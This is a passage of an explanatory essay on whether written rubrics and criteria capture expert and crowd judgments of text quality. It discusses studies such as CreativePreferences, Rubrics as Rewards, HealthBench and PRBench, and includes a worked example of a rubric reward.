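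Another experiment suggests that ordinary prose can capture much of what the criteria missed. A language model described each Reddit story in 60 words, without knowing which stories were popular. A predictor trained on these descriptions scored 0.771, compared with 0.665 for the criteria and 0.802 for a predictor trained on the same number of full stories. The descriptions therefore preserved 77% of the full stories' advantage over the criteria. In a smaller trial, rewriting the descriptions as flat plot summaries without praise or blame made almost no difference.

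The descriptions may have worked because the model that wrote them used unstated judgment about what to mention. Even so, 60 words of plain English could convey most of what the criteria had missed. For these stories, the difficulty was largely in breaking a judgment into separate criteria. In Collins's terms, some of the gap may be relational, meaning that somebody could state it but has not. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study.

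Spangher and colleagues interpret variation in the gap as a sign of collective tacit knowledge. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment (rank correlation 0.46 across the 28 tasks), and larger for crowd votes than for selections by editors or juries. The relationship is modest and leaves most of the variation between tasks unexplained. Crowds also differ from juries in other ways. For example, a vote total depends on who happened to see the text.

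The researchers ruled out many other explanations for the gap, but they don't claim to have proved that it is tacit knowledge of the kind a person holds.

### Choosing by written criteria

On real texts, choosing by the written criteria alone was less accurate than using the trained model. The CreativePreferences study tested how often each method picked the answer that the questioner had accepted, using 992 math questions from a public forum. The trained model picked it 56.8% of the time, the criteria 50.1% and a random choice 42.4%.

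The researchers then had three language models write stories, jokes or math answers for each prompt, and mixed these with texts by people. Each predictor ranked the whole collection, and the researchers checked where its top-ranked text stood in the other predictor's ranking. In the main text, the trained model's top-ranked text reaches the 0.7 percentile of the criteria's ranking, but the criteria's top-ranked text reaches only the 0.6 percentile of the trained model's ranking. Spangher and colleagues conclude that giving more weight to written criteria loses unwritten preference, but giving more weight to unwritten preference does not lose the written criteria.

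The appendix gives more precise figures, 0.71 and 0.69. The difference is 0.023, with a margin of error from 0.004 to 0.042, and it is slightly reversed for math answers. The researchers also didn't train any model on the criteria, so they haven't shown that training would move answers away from unwritten preference.

It isn't clear that the trained model chose better stories here either. For the largest set of story prompts, the story that scored highest on the criteria was written by a person 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the story the trained model scored highest. There is no record of which stories readers would have preferred.

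### Is a preference a claim that can be true?

"I prefer this story" can be a true claim about the speaker, and "Readers upvoted this story more than most" is a checkable claim about readers. A count of votes can't establish the further claim that the story is good. CreativePreferences tests how well predictors match the choices that people made. It notes that citations measure attention, and that accepting a code change reflects the maintainers' priorities as well as the change's quality.

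This limits what we can learn from the study about hunches like the surveyor's. A model trained on people's choices learns whatever wins approval, including things nobody would defend as a reason. For example, raters tend to prefer assertive answers. The search for false cues was good at finding dates, formatting and boilerplate, but a persuasive tone could easily count as part of the writing's quality. The part of people's preferences that was not put into words may therefore include both good taste and the weaknesses that an evidence requirement is meant to guard against.

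A surveyor's hunch about a roof can be checked against past inspections. Suppose one in ten old roofs in the area has hidden rot, and the surveyor has flagged 90% of the rotten roofs and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 roofs, the surveyor would flag 9 rotten ones and 9 sound ones, so a flagged roof has a 50% chance of being rotten. That is high enough to justify paying for an inspection, even though the surveyor hasn't explained the hunch.

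Developers could score a model's hunches about roof photographs in the same way if someone had inspected enough of the roofs. Ratings from house buyers would be a poor substitute for inspections, because a buyer who wants the house may prefer a reassuring answer.

### Rubrics in place of evidence

For most expert judgments, no such record exists. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is that developers can automatically reward a model when a program can check its answer.

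Many developers are now trying to extend this kind of training with *rubrics*, written lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. The factuality reward in Meta's experiment depended on whether a web page supported each claim, whereas a rubric's reward depends on what an expert decided in advance a good answer should contain.

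Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, usually with a good reference answer to work from. Each criterion *j* has a weight *wⱼ*, and *cⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. In the simpler version of their method, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

*R* = Σ *wⱼcⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose the rubric for the house buyer's question has two essential criteria (comparing the monthly costs with her rent and recommending a full survey), one important criterion (mentioning the risk of flooding) and one optional criterion (suggesting a visit in the rain). An answer that meets all but the flooding criterion earns 2.3/3.0 = 77%. If the model adds a correct warning about the roof, it still earns 77%, because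 a rubric works like a leave-out rule for anything its author did not foresee.

The version that performed best is less rigid. The judge model reads the rubric but gives the answer a single overall mark from 1 to 10, so it can credit the warning about the roof if it identifies the warning as valuable.

Gunjal and colleagues used this version to train a small model on medical questions and compared it with other training methods. They tested the results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

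| Training method | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics transferred much of what doctors look for, and a model with a reference answer could write them about as well as people. But the test also consists of doctors' written criteria. Anything doctors notice but can't put into words is missing from both the training and the test, so these scores can't be used to measure how much the rubrics leave out.

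Writing a judgment down doesn't remove the need for judgment either. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing models on law and finance, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion had to be clear enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer met it. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Yet when two experts used the criteria to grade the same answers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.589. The two figures use different measures, but the second is low enough that experts could often be reading the same words differently. Language models used as graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so the disagreement isn't simply a failure of automatic grading.

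Spangher and colleagues cite a similar case from outside AI, in which food-safety inspectors who applied one written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. It helped to have inspectors review each other's work rather than add more rules, as Collins's account of collective knowledge would lead us to expect.

Requiring clear criteria can also limit which tasks a benchmark includes. ByteDance Seed, the Chinese company's AI research group, built *Xpertbench* (2026) from professional tasks submitted by experts. It kept only tasks with clearly definable success criteria and excluded those that relied on "subjective preference." This makes grading more consistent, but it may exclude tasks that depend on an experienced person's feel for the situation. If developers choose training tasks the same way, models get little practice at the judgments that are hardest to write down.

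Zou and Xu (2026) raise two further objections to rubrics in *Creative Quality Alignment*. They argue that a fixed list misses merits its author didn't anticipate, and that adding up separate marks doesn't account for how qualities depend on each other. For example, a character's psychology affects whether a story's plot makes sense, which in turn affects the tone. They prefer to train models on experts' explanations of whole judgments. Their experiment used about 100 such explanations and measured changes in the probabilities a small model gave to words. No readers judged the model's writing, so the experiment doesn't show that this approach produces better stories than rubrics do.

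The CreativePreferences data allow a direct test of the objection to adding up marks. The study compared a simple weighted sum of the criteria with models that let one criterion's importance depend on another. On two sets of questions and answers, the more flexible models improved the score by at most 0.004. On stories, where Zou and Xu's argument should apply most strongly, the weighted sum did slightly better, scoring 0.658 against 0.655 for a model that could combine criteria in pairs. At least for predicting upvotes, the problem was what the criteria left out or measured badly, not how they were combined.
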